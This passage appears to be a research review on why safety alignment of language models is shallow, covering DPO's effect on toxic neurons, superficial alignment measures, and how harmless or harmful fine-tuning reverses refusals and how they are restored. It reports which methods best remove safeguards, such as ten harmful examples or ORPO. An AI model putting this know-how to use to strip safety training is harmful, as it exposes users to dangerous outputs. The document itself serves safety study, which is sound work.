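The KL penalty doesn't force a policy to refuse only at the start of a reply. It is an average over the policy's own replies, so a change that applies only after a rare opening barely increases it. Suppose the policy starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, and the reference model would stop and refuse after such a start 5% of the time. Making the policy always refuse at that point adds 3.0 nats on those replies, but only 0.0003 nats on average. A policy that can still refuse late in a reply is therefore almost as close to the reference model as one that refuses only at the start. But it also gets almost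 no extra reward, so training does little to push the policy toward it.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training signal. In SFT, the push on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. They prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token in a refusal, those tokens contribute almost nothing to learning under either SFT or DPO.

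Real base models are less certain of the next token than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. At that probability the push is still half its maximum, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, so this mechanism probably explains only part of the concentration.

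Under their formal definition, alignment is shallow if the aligned model matches the training data up to some early position and matches the base model beyond some later position. The definition sets no limit on the later position, so depth is a matter of degree. Measurements in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) support this view. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies, baseline training lowered each token's log-probability by 3.3 on average, making a token about 27 times less likely, while training in stages lowered it by 9.0.

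### Toxic neurons that survive DPO

Measuring a model's output can't show what happened to the mechanisms that produced its old behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for these mechanisms in GPT-2 medium, a small language model, before and after they trained it with DPO to avoid toxic text.

The researchers focused on the feed-forward layers. Each neuron in these layers has a key vector, which determines when it activates, and a value vector, which it then adds to the model's internal state. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the internal state, then searched for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Many of these promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the internal state cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on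 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

DPO reduced the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO (1 means the same direction). The toxic neurons activated less because the internal state that reached them had shifted.

A small shift in the internal state can be enough to keep a neuron off. Suppose a neuron activates when the dot product of its key and the internal state is positive. With a key of (1, −1) and a state of (3.0, 2.8), the product is 0.2 and the neuron activates. If earlier layers move the state to (2.8, 2.9), the product is −0.1 and the neuron stays off, although its weights are the same. In GPT-2, the shift was the sum of tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues made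 seven of them respond more strongly, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

Later work cast doubt on how much of DPO's effect comes from silencing toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-wrote, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their post-DPO activations. If silencing these neurons were the main mechanism, this should have produced most of the improvement that DPO does. It produced 24% of it in GPT-2 medium and less in three larger models (16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B).

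The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half (52% to 58%) moved the internal state away from toxicity, while the others moved it toward toxicity, and the improvement was the difference between the two. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activations of all the helpful neurons, toxicity fell below DPO's level in two models and came close to it in the other two. This is partly because they left out the neurons that hurt. The result does show that the effect is widely spread, but identifying half the neurons in a network explains little about how the effect works.

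According to both papers, the pretrained model's mechanisms remain after alignment training. Yang and colleagues also found cosine similarities of 0.99 between the value vectors before and after training, and they describe the harmful capabilities as thinly masked.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term keeps the changes small and spread out, but they didn't train a model without it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference-training methods in three model architectures, and its results make a simple version of this idea unlikely. DPO and ORPO often distorted the model's internal representations, making preferences harder to read from them, while PPO and SimPO largely preserved them. DPO has a reference model, and ORPO and SimPO don't, so having a reference model can't be what determines how much internal structure survives.

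### Wrappers around old abilities

Ordinary fine-tuning, with no KL penalty, can also leave old abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter, usually a, appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a's, so a model that could already count a's only needed to add one.

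Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small, localised adjustment on top of an existing ability. At a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons disabled the wrapper, and the model could count a's again. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's internal state. A higher learning rate sometimes did more damage to the old ability.

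The researchers also measured how fast retraining restored the old ability after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the new task. When pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting b's, the model recovered its ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had included very little, recovery took about 3,000 steps. That was only a third fewer than the 4,500 steps needed by a comparison model that had never learned to count a's, and that model succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

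In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models trained to write short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, using three kinds of training data and two learning rates. They then retrained the models to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the control and for the two fine-tuned models that started from the same low level.

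| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The other four fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining, so fine-tuning had not really suppressed the behaviour. The percentages are also rough, since nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The faster recovery is plausible, especially since the training loss also fell faster than in the control, but its size is uncertain.

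Lee and colleagues note that these wrappers were localised, whereas the changes they found after DPO were spread through the network. They suggest that the KL penalty may explain the difference. But the two studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect. If anything, Jain and colleagues' results suggest that old abilities can survive without a KL penalty.

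Larger models show a similar mixture of old and new. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. To locate stored facts, they gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from when it processed a true statement about Paris. If the replacement made the model judge the false statement true, that part of the network probably carried the relevant fact.

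In Llama-3.1-8B, the locations in the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The researchers set the weaker effects to zero before comparing, so these figures describe only the most important locations. Internal states from the base model also worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

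Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to truthfulness and refusal. The truthfulness direction was nearly the same before and after post-training. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's version had little effect in the post-trained model. Refusal therefore seems to be one place where post-training builds something new, while much of the model's knowledge stays as it was.

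### Style and substance

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Its proponents, Zhou and colleagues, showed in 2023 that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong assistant.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all of a base model except its output matrix, which turns the internal state into next-token scores, and trained a correction to that matrix to match the aligned version's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. The correction can change which tokens the model chooses but not how it processes the text. They count whatever part of alignment the correction recovers as superficial.

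The table gives the share of the aligned model's improvement that the correction recovered, in percent, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Toxicity | Safety | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 100 | 94 | 53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100 | 100 | 67 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 93 | 74 | 25 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 100 | 100 | 74 | 38 |

By this measure, avoiding toxic text and refusing harmful requests are almost entirely superficial, while mathematics is not. The corrected models set out their working step by step, as the aligned models did, but made mistakes in it. One added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. Another, asked how far someone runs in a week if they do three 60-metre sprints on each of three days, did not multiply by the number of days. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning and combining information from context depend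 on deeper changes.

Their results also connect shallow content with shallow output. The base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, and the correction removed nearly all of that difference but less of the difference in later tokens.

Every request in the safety test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that the corrected model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it can, that is only because the base model's internal state already contained the distinction, so "superficial" here describes only what training had to add.

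A change to one layer can also be large. In Llama-2-7B, the output matrix has about 131 million entries. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method for this reason and proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or adapter weights, all compressed. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the paper's figures are upper limits.

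On this measure, even mathematics looks fairly superficial. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-weight base version of Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without help, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. On the same test, correcting only the output layer of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 took a much longer program than other methods and gave a lower score. The finding that mathematical ability lies deeper than safety may therefore be due more to the limits of correcting only the output layer than to mathematics itself.

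Post-training still made a large difference. The base version of the 7-billion-weight model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version came close to its best with 10,000. Post-training also raised the best score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of this effect is probably due to familiarity with the test, because the post-training data included practice problems for it. But the results suggest that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, and sometimes adds to them.

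Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the same measure could apply to unsafe abilities. By this measure, safety training would be deep if no short program could bring back the unsafe behaviour, regardless of where the training changed the network.

Preference training may also favour style because people's comparisons do. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that could change a model only by strengthening or weakening interpretable features of its internal state. When optimised on human preferences, the adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting rather than on those for concepts such as honesty. Ordinary DPO is less constrained and might change the model differently, so this result is better evidence about what the preference data rewards than about what DPO changes inside a model.

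### When leaving abilities intact is the aim

Much of this evidence would be good news in a study of forgetting. Du and colleagues found, for example, that facts stay where they were, which is what developers hope for when they keep a model close to its starting point. Even the toxic neurons may be worth keeping, since a model that moderates online comments has to recognise insults. Lee and colleagues observe that the change they found meets the DPO objective, which is to avoid toxic text while preserving as much of the original model as possible.

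Some researchers deliberately concentrate safety training on the first few tokens. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given safety instructions, on replies to 500 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially high at words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

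They then used the instructed copy as the teacher for self-distillation, which concentrates the training signal where the model and its teacher disagree. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than SFT-based methods, with gains of 5.5 points for this model and 8.9 points for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. It also improved resistance to adversarial prompts. They say the method protects the model's reasoning because it changes only the tokens where the model decides whether to comply.

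Yang and colleagues suggest that preserving language quality may unavoidably make safety shallow. They infer this from how thinly DPO spreads its changes, and didn't test it by training a model that was allowed to change more. They also treat closeness to the original model as a single quantity, although a model can change a lot on harmful requests and very little on everything else.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports a similar pattern. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout replies on safety data and was low on general data. Part of the high KL may come from new habits of reasoning rather than stronger resistance to harmful text, so this result is weaker evidence of depth than a measurement on harmful answers would be. Still, it suggests that a deep change on harmful requests need not spread to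 ordinary ones.

Abilities that serve both harmless and harmful purposes are harder cases. A model may need the same knowledge of how a poison affects the body to help a doctor as to help a poisoner. Removing that knowledge would make the model less useful, but keeping it means that safety depends on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Finding that the knowledge is still there doesn't establish how robust that tendency is.

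## How easily fine-tuning reverses trained behaviour

Researchers can test how durable a trained behaviour is by training the model further and checking whether the behaviour survives. Reversal is the loss of trained behaviour after further fine-tuning. It can be deliberate, as when someone trains a model to answer harmful requests, or accidental, as when training on harmless material weakens a model's refusals. Restoration is training the model again to bring the lost behaviour back. Most studies test refusals and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers.

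Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, published the first widely cited results showing that fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless examples can reverse safety training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to make it answer most harmful requests. Fine-tuning it instead for one pass over a public collection of everyday instructions raised the share of replies with the worst harmfulness score from 5.5% to 31.8%. The same training raised the share from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

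The models trained on harmful examples also answered kinds of requests that the examples did not cover. In their policy brief about this work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) infer that fine-tuning mostly exposes behaviour the model already had.

### A hundred harmless examples

More recent experiments have found larger accidental losses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and made two safer versions of each, one trained on 256 examples of refusals and the other on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model, including the originals, on 100 or 5,000 everyday instructions. The table shows the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%, both as percentages.

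| Model | Attack success: before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, 256 refusals | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
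| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

The contrast is clearest in Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples while its attack success rate rose by 56 to 72 points. Llama lost more general ability, and its MMLU score was close to chance after 5,000 examples. Few developers would accept that much damage, so these runs probably overstate the loss from careful fine-tuning.

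Refusals might be fragile only because the model learned them last. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained the original models on other material and then on the same 100 instructions. Their science-question test is a weak control, because both models scored above 92% before the extra training. In their more useful test, of news content, the extra training raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and training on the 100 instructions then lowered it only to 37.9. So at least one recently learned ability was retained much better than refusals were.

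Llama was no more resistant to fine-tuning when Guo and colleagues aligned it with DPO instead of SFT. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the released Llama resisted 44.8% of requests, and the version trained on 10,000 refusals resisted 90.5%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that version resisted 47.0%. By this measure, fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of the extra safety training but did not make the model worse than the released one.

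Some earlier work attributed the loss of safety behaviour to a few unusual examples in harmless datasets, whose gradients conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least. With one selection method, attacks on Llama succeeded 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With another method, they succeeded 62% to 71% of the time. Conflicting examples can therefore make the loss of safety behaviour worse, but it also happens without them.

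### What LoRA and flatness-seeking training protect

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which trains the model towards weights that still work well when changed slightly. The ranges below show attack success in percent across the three versions of each model.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
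|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60–86 | 68–75 | 64–72 | 58–69 |
| ASAM | 42–78 | 49–69 | 19–33 | 34–60 |
| LoRA | 2–25 | 31–59 | 0–5 | 9–21 |

LoRA helped much more than ASAM, which did little for Llama even with 100 examples. Both methods protected refusals less well as the number of examples grew, though LoRA still helped Qwen a lot at 5,000 examples.

The LoRA runs also give clearer evidence of accidental loss. After 5,000 examples, no LoRA model had lost more than 3.4 points on MMLU, but the Llama versions answered 31% to 59% of harmful requests. A developer who tested only general ability would probably not notice the problem.

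Some of LoRA's advantage may come from its relatively low learning rate. It was four times the full fine-tuning rate, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns best at about ten times that rate.

### Which harmless training weakens refusals

The subject of the training data matters too. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on harmless data, mostly with LoRA. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

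Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals the most. In seven of the chat models, one collection of these instructions weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs and another in 18 of 21. Programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but the mathematics questions raised the rate of harmful answers in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed could differ by as much as 26 points.

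*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics questions made models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, substantially less safe. In Cao and colleagues' runs, however, that model answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests after mathematics training. Whether a dataset is safe to train on therefore probably depends on the training setup as well as the subject.

Reinforcement learning may do less damage than SFT. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that Qwen2.5 models kept or improved their safety when trained on mathematics or code with rewards for correct answers. Their theoretical argument uses the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective. For example, if 90% of the reference model's correct replies to a prompt are safe, and so are 90% of its incorrect ones, training makes correct replies more likely, but 90%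 of the optimal policy's replies are still safe.

This argument treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for mathematics and harmful requests. The comparison with SFT is also imperfect, because the SFT models were public reasoning models with different training data. Still, the result fits the evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

### Recognising harm without refusing

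A model that stops refusing may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

The probes worked as well as before at the last token of the request in all 138 models, even in one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the reply, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and to 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, and those that the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

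The recognition of harm was less intact on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% in models with weakened refusals. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

Guo and colleagues similarly describe refusal as a route near the model's output that connects the recognition of harm to the wording of a refusal. In their account, fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this route but leaves the recognition intact.

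Their first evidence comes from the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses to estimate the importance of individual weights. In its full matrix form $F$, it also covers combinations of weights. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F \Delta,$$

averaged over harmful requests. Each independent direction has a curvature $\lambda$, and moving a distance $a$ along it changes the outputs by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$ nats. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, moving 0.1 along each adds 0.5 nats and 0.005 nats.

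The route is low-rank in the sense that refusals depended on relatively few directions. In Llama, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Safety training reduced the curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the curvature for science questions rose 1.2-fold.

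It is unclear whether this rise causes the loss of refusals or results from it. Guo and colleagues estimate the curvature from the gradients of fixed refusal texts, which are small when the model gives those refusals high probability and grow when it no longer does. The estimated curvature would therefore probably fall after safety training and rise after its reversal, whatever the mechanism.

Guo and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using activation patching. They gave the aligned and fine-tuned models the same harmful request and copied the aligned model's internal state at the start of the reply into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. They then measured the refusal margin, which is the score of the most likely refusal word minus that of the most likely compliance word. If the margin is +5 in the aligned model and −3 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that raises it to +1 restores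 half the difference.

Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the aligned model made the aligned model's margin negative.

The 96.9% figure is limited evidence of where the change began. The last layer's state leads almost directly to the scores for the next word, so copying it nearly copies the aligned model's choice of first word, even if the change began in an earlier layer. The smaller effects of patches in earlier layers are better evidence that the late layers matter. But in Cao and colleagues' models, the change became visible between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The evidence that something changes just before the reply begins is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change is confined to the last layers.

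### How an update can bend toward safety-relevant directions

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task might affect refusals even if they depend on only a few directions among billions, which an update would seem very unlikely to hit. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The first step can be orthogonal to the safety-relevant directions, meaning that it does not move along them, but the gradient changes as the weights move, so later steps may.

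After a short training time $t$, the change in the weights $w$ is approximately

$$w(t) - w(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g,$$

where $g$ is the initial gradient of the new task's loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Even if $g$ has no component along a safety-relevant direction, $Hg$ may have one.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $s$, both starting at zero. Refusals depend only on $s$, with a curvature of 100, and the new task's loss is $-x - xs$. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only $x$. But as soon as $x$ is positive, increasing $s$ also reduces the loss. After time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $t^2/2$. The damage to refusals is then

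$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times \left(\tfrac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = 12.5\,t^4,$$

or 0.00125 nats at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 nats at $t = 0.2$. Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold: refusals depend on a few directions of high curvature, the first step nearly misses those directions, and the curvature of the new task bends later steps into them. The proof also assumes that the original model is already optimal for the safety behaviour and that training follows the gradient continuously.

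A defence that removes only the harmful part of the first step could fail under these conditions. But Springer and colleagues go too far in calling the degradation inevitable, because they did not measure whether the third condition holds in real models, which would have taken too much computation.

They tested their account on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B by measuring how far each final weight change lay along safety-relevant directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was usually greater for datasets that did more harm, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. The measure uses only the endpoint of training, so it cannot show whether the path there bent. Some training on harmless data did no measurable damage. After LoRA training on mathematics problems, Llama's average harmfulness score was 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

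Cao and colleagues' checkpoints also don't show a slow start. In runs that weakened refusals, harmful answers rose 9 points in the first 25 of 200 steps, out of an eventual increase of 22 points. If the fourth-power law held for the whole run, only 0.02% of the increase would have occurred by then. The law covers only the earliest part of training, so it could still hold before that checkpoint, but it doesn't explain most of the increase.

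*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including "elasticity" (a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour) and similarity between the new data and the safety data.

### Restoring refusals

Accidental loss of safety behaviour can be easy to repair. After fine-tuning models on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with only ten safety examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

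Scores on general tests mostly stayed the same or improved slightly, but two fully fine-tuned models lost 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions. These tests also don't measure whether the restored models started refusing harmless requests, which would make a 0% attack success rate much less impressive.

Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals without any training. In the Llama version trained on 256 refusals, it reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9%. Base models also refuse far more often when given such an opening, so this result doesn't show that anything from safety training remained, although Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's safety-relevant representations survived. The ten-example result is better evidence, though a comparison with a model that never had safety training would make it stronger.

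### Which methods misalign and realign best

Repair is harder when someone has removed the safeguards deliberately. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Four of the methods used SFT with LoRA or one of three similar techniques, and the other two were the preference methods DPO and ORPO. The researchers used each method to make the models unsafe, then tried to restore safety in two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Three other models judged the replies to 1,900 unsafe questions by majority vote.

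| | Making models unsafe | Restoring safety |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Most effective, and the only method that worked on Gemma 2 | Partly effective |
| DPO | Less effective | Most effective overall, but reduced Llama's general ability |
| LoRA | Needed the fewest examples | Partly effective |

ORPO did little harm to general ability, lowering the average score across the four models from 74.7 to 73.6. LoRA lowered it to 68.5.

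Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between ORPO and DPO to their losses. ORPO's SFT term trains the model to give harmful answers, while DPO can weaken refusals without teaching the model to answer. For one harmful request, they found that DPO replaced the apologies in Gemma 2's later layers with hesitation, whereas ORPO replaced them with harmful content.

When the aim is to restore safety, copying particular replies may be a disadvantage. The preferred replies in ordinary safety data vary, and some are preferred only because they are less harmful than the alternative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ORPO and SFT learn the wording of these replies, while DPO learns what makes one reply safer than another. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used different datasets for the two tasks, so the data may account for part of the asymmetry.

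Further safety training sometimes made models less safe. Every method except ORPO failed to misalign Gemma 2, and the versions those methods produced became less safe when Zhang and colleagues gave them more safety training with LoRA or ORPO. The same sometimes happened to Llama after it was misaligned with DPO.

Over five rounds of misaligning and realigning Llama with ORPO, both kinds of training became less effective and general ability fell modestly, so each round probably does more than switch an intact behaviour off and on. Guo and colleagues quickly restored behaviour that models had lost by accident, so their results may not be a good guide to models deliberately trained to be harmful.

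### Beyond refusal rates

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion weights, and the largest had 32 billion. The main exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now old. Guo and colleagues used SFT or DPO for safety training and did not test whether refusals learned through reinforcement learning would last longer.

Refusal rates also measure alignment narrowly, and an average rate can hide uneven losses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories. A model's honesty could also change independently of its refusals. Springer and colleagues trained models on bad medical and financial advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, but scored them only on their replies to harmful requests.

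## Whether small changes are the reason alignment is fragile

Refusals are easy to undo, and many alignment methods change a model only slightly, but these two facts don't establish that the small change causes the fragility. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shapes AI models, comes close to claiming that it does. It notes that safety training is easy to undo and infers that such training creates only shallow structures. Using that shallowness to explain the fragility is circular unless someone measures shallowness separately.

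Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Alignment training moves the model only a little.
2. Behaviour that came from a small move takes only a small move to undo.
3. A larger move would therefore last longer.

### How far alignment training moves a model

By most measures, alignment training changes the model only a little. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, every set of weights pointed in almost the same direction after DPO as before. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites similar evidence that safety training barely adjusts the weights of feed-forward layers.

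Alignment need not change the outputs much either. In Qi and colleagues' test, 31.4% of the replies from the base version of Llama-2-7B were already acceptable. If that rate were the same for every request, a policy only $-\ln 0.314 \approx 1.2$ nats from the base model could give acceptable replies every time. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the distance would be 1.9 nats. These are minimums, and real training may go further, especially on harmful requests.

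### Whether undoing it takes a small move

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how far harmless fine-tuning moves a model from both its aligned and its pretrained versions. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 everyday instructions, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each example produced. Before fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

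| Model and examples | Attack success (%) | KL, aligned model | KL, pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medium gradients | 5.8 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, random | 12.7 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, largest gradients | 18.4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Llama, medium gradients | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Llama, random | 9.8 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Llama, largest gradients | 15.1 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Llama fits the argument fairly well. Its attack success rate rose almost fivefold while its outputs stayed much closer to the aligned model's than to the pretrained model's. Qwen fits less well. Two of its three versions ended up further from the aligned model than from the pretrained one, so the change that weakened Qwen's refusals was not small compared with the change alignment had made.

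In both models, the versions that moved furthest from the aligned model lost the most safety. This shows that the size of the later change matters, but it doesn't establish that the size of the original change does.

Bach and colleagues suggest that training on examples with large gradients moves a model back toward its pretrained behaviour. The KL figures are consistent with this, but most of those examples had very short answers, unlike a chat model's usual long replies, so the models may have moved closer to the pretrained version only in style. The evidence from the weights is also weak. In Llama's last feed-forward layer, the gradients' average cosine similarity with the direction back to the pretrained weights was almost the same for the large-gradient examples (0.104) as for the medium ones (0.102).

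The direction of a later change matters as well as its size. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes earlier work on a "safety basin", a region around the aligned weights where random changes leave refusals intact. Fine-tuning moves the weights out of this region.

The content of the new data also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in an instruction dataset, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Safety improved slightly after one pass and later fell a little below its original level, but it fell much less than after training on the dataset's original answers. So fine-tuning itself does little harm if the text contains nothing new to the model.

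### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why a model should easily return to its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They explain it through data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens need shorter codes. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them all with one shared code, and a code of limited size will favour the largest dataset.

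Their theorem considers a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller third dataset that represents later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model's compression of each of the other datasets changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

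Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so a spring 1,000 times as stiff as the other stretches a thousandth as far. Stiffness corresponds to dataset size, and stretch corresponds to the change in KL divergence between the model and each dataset.

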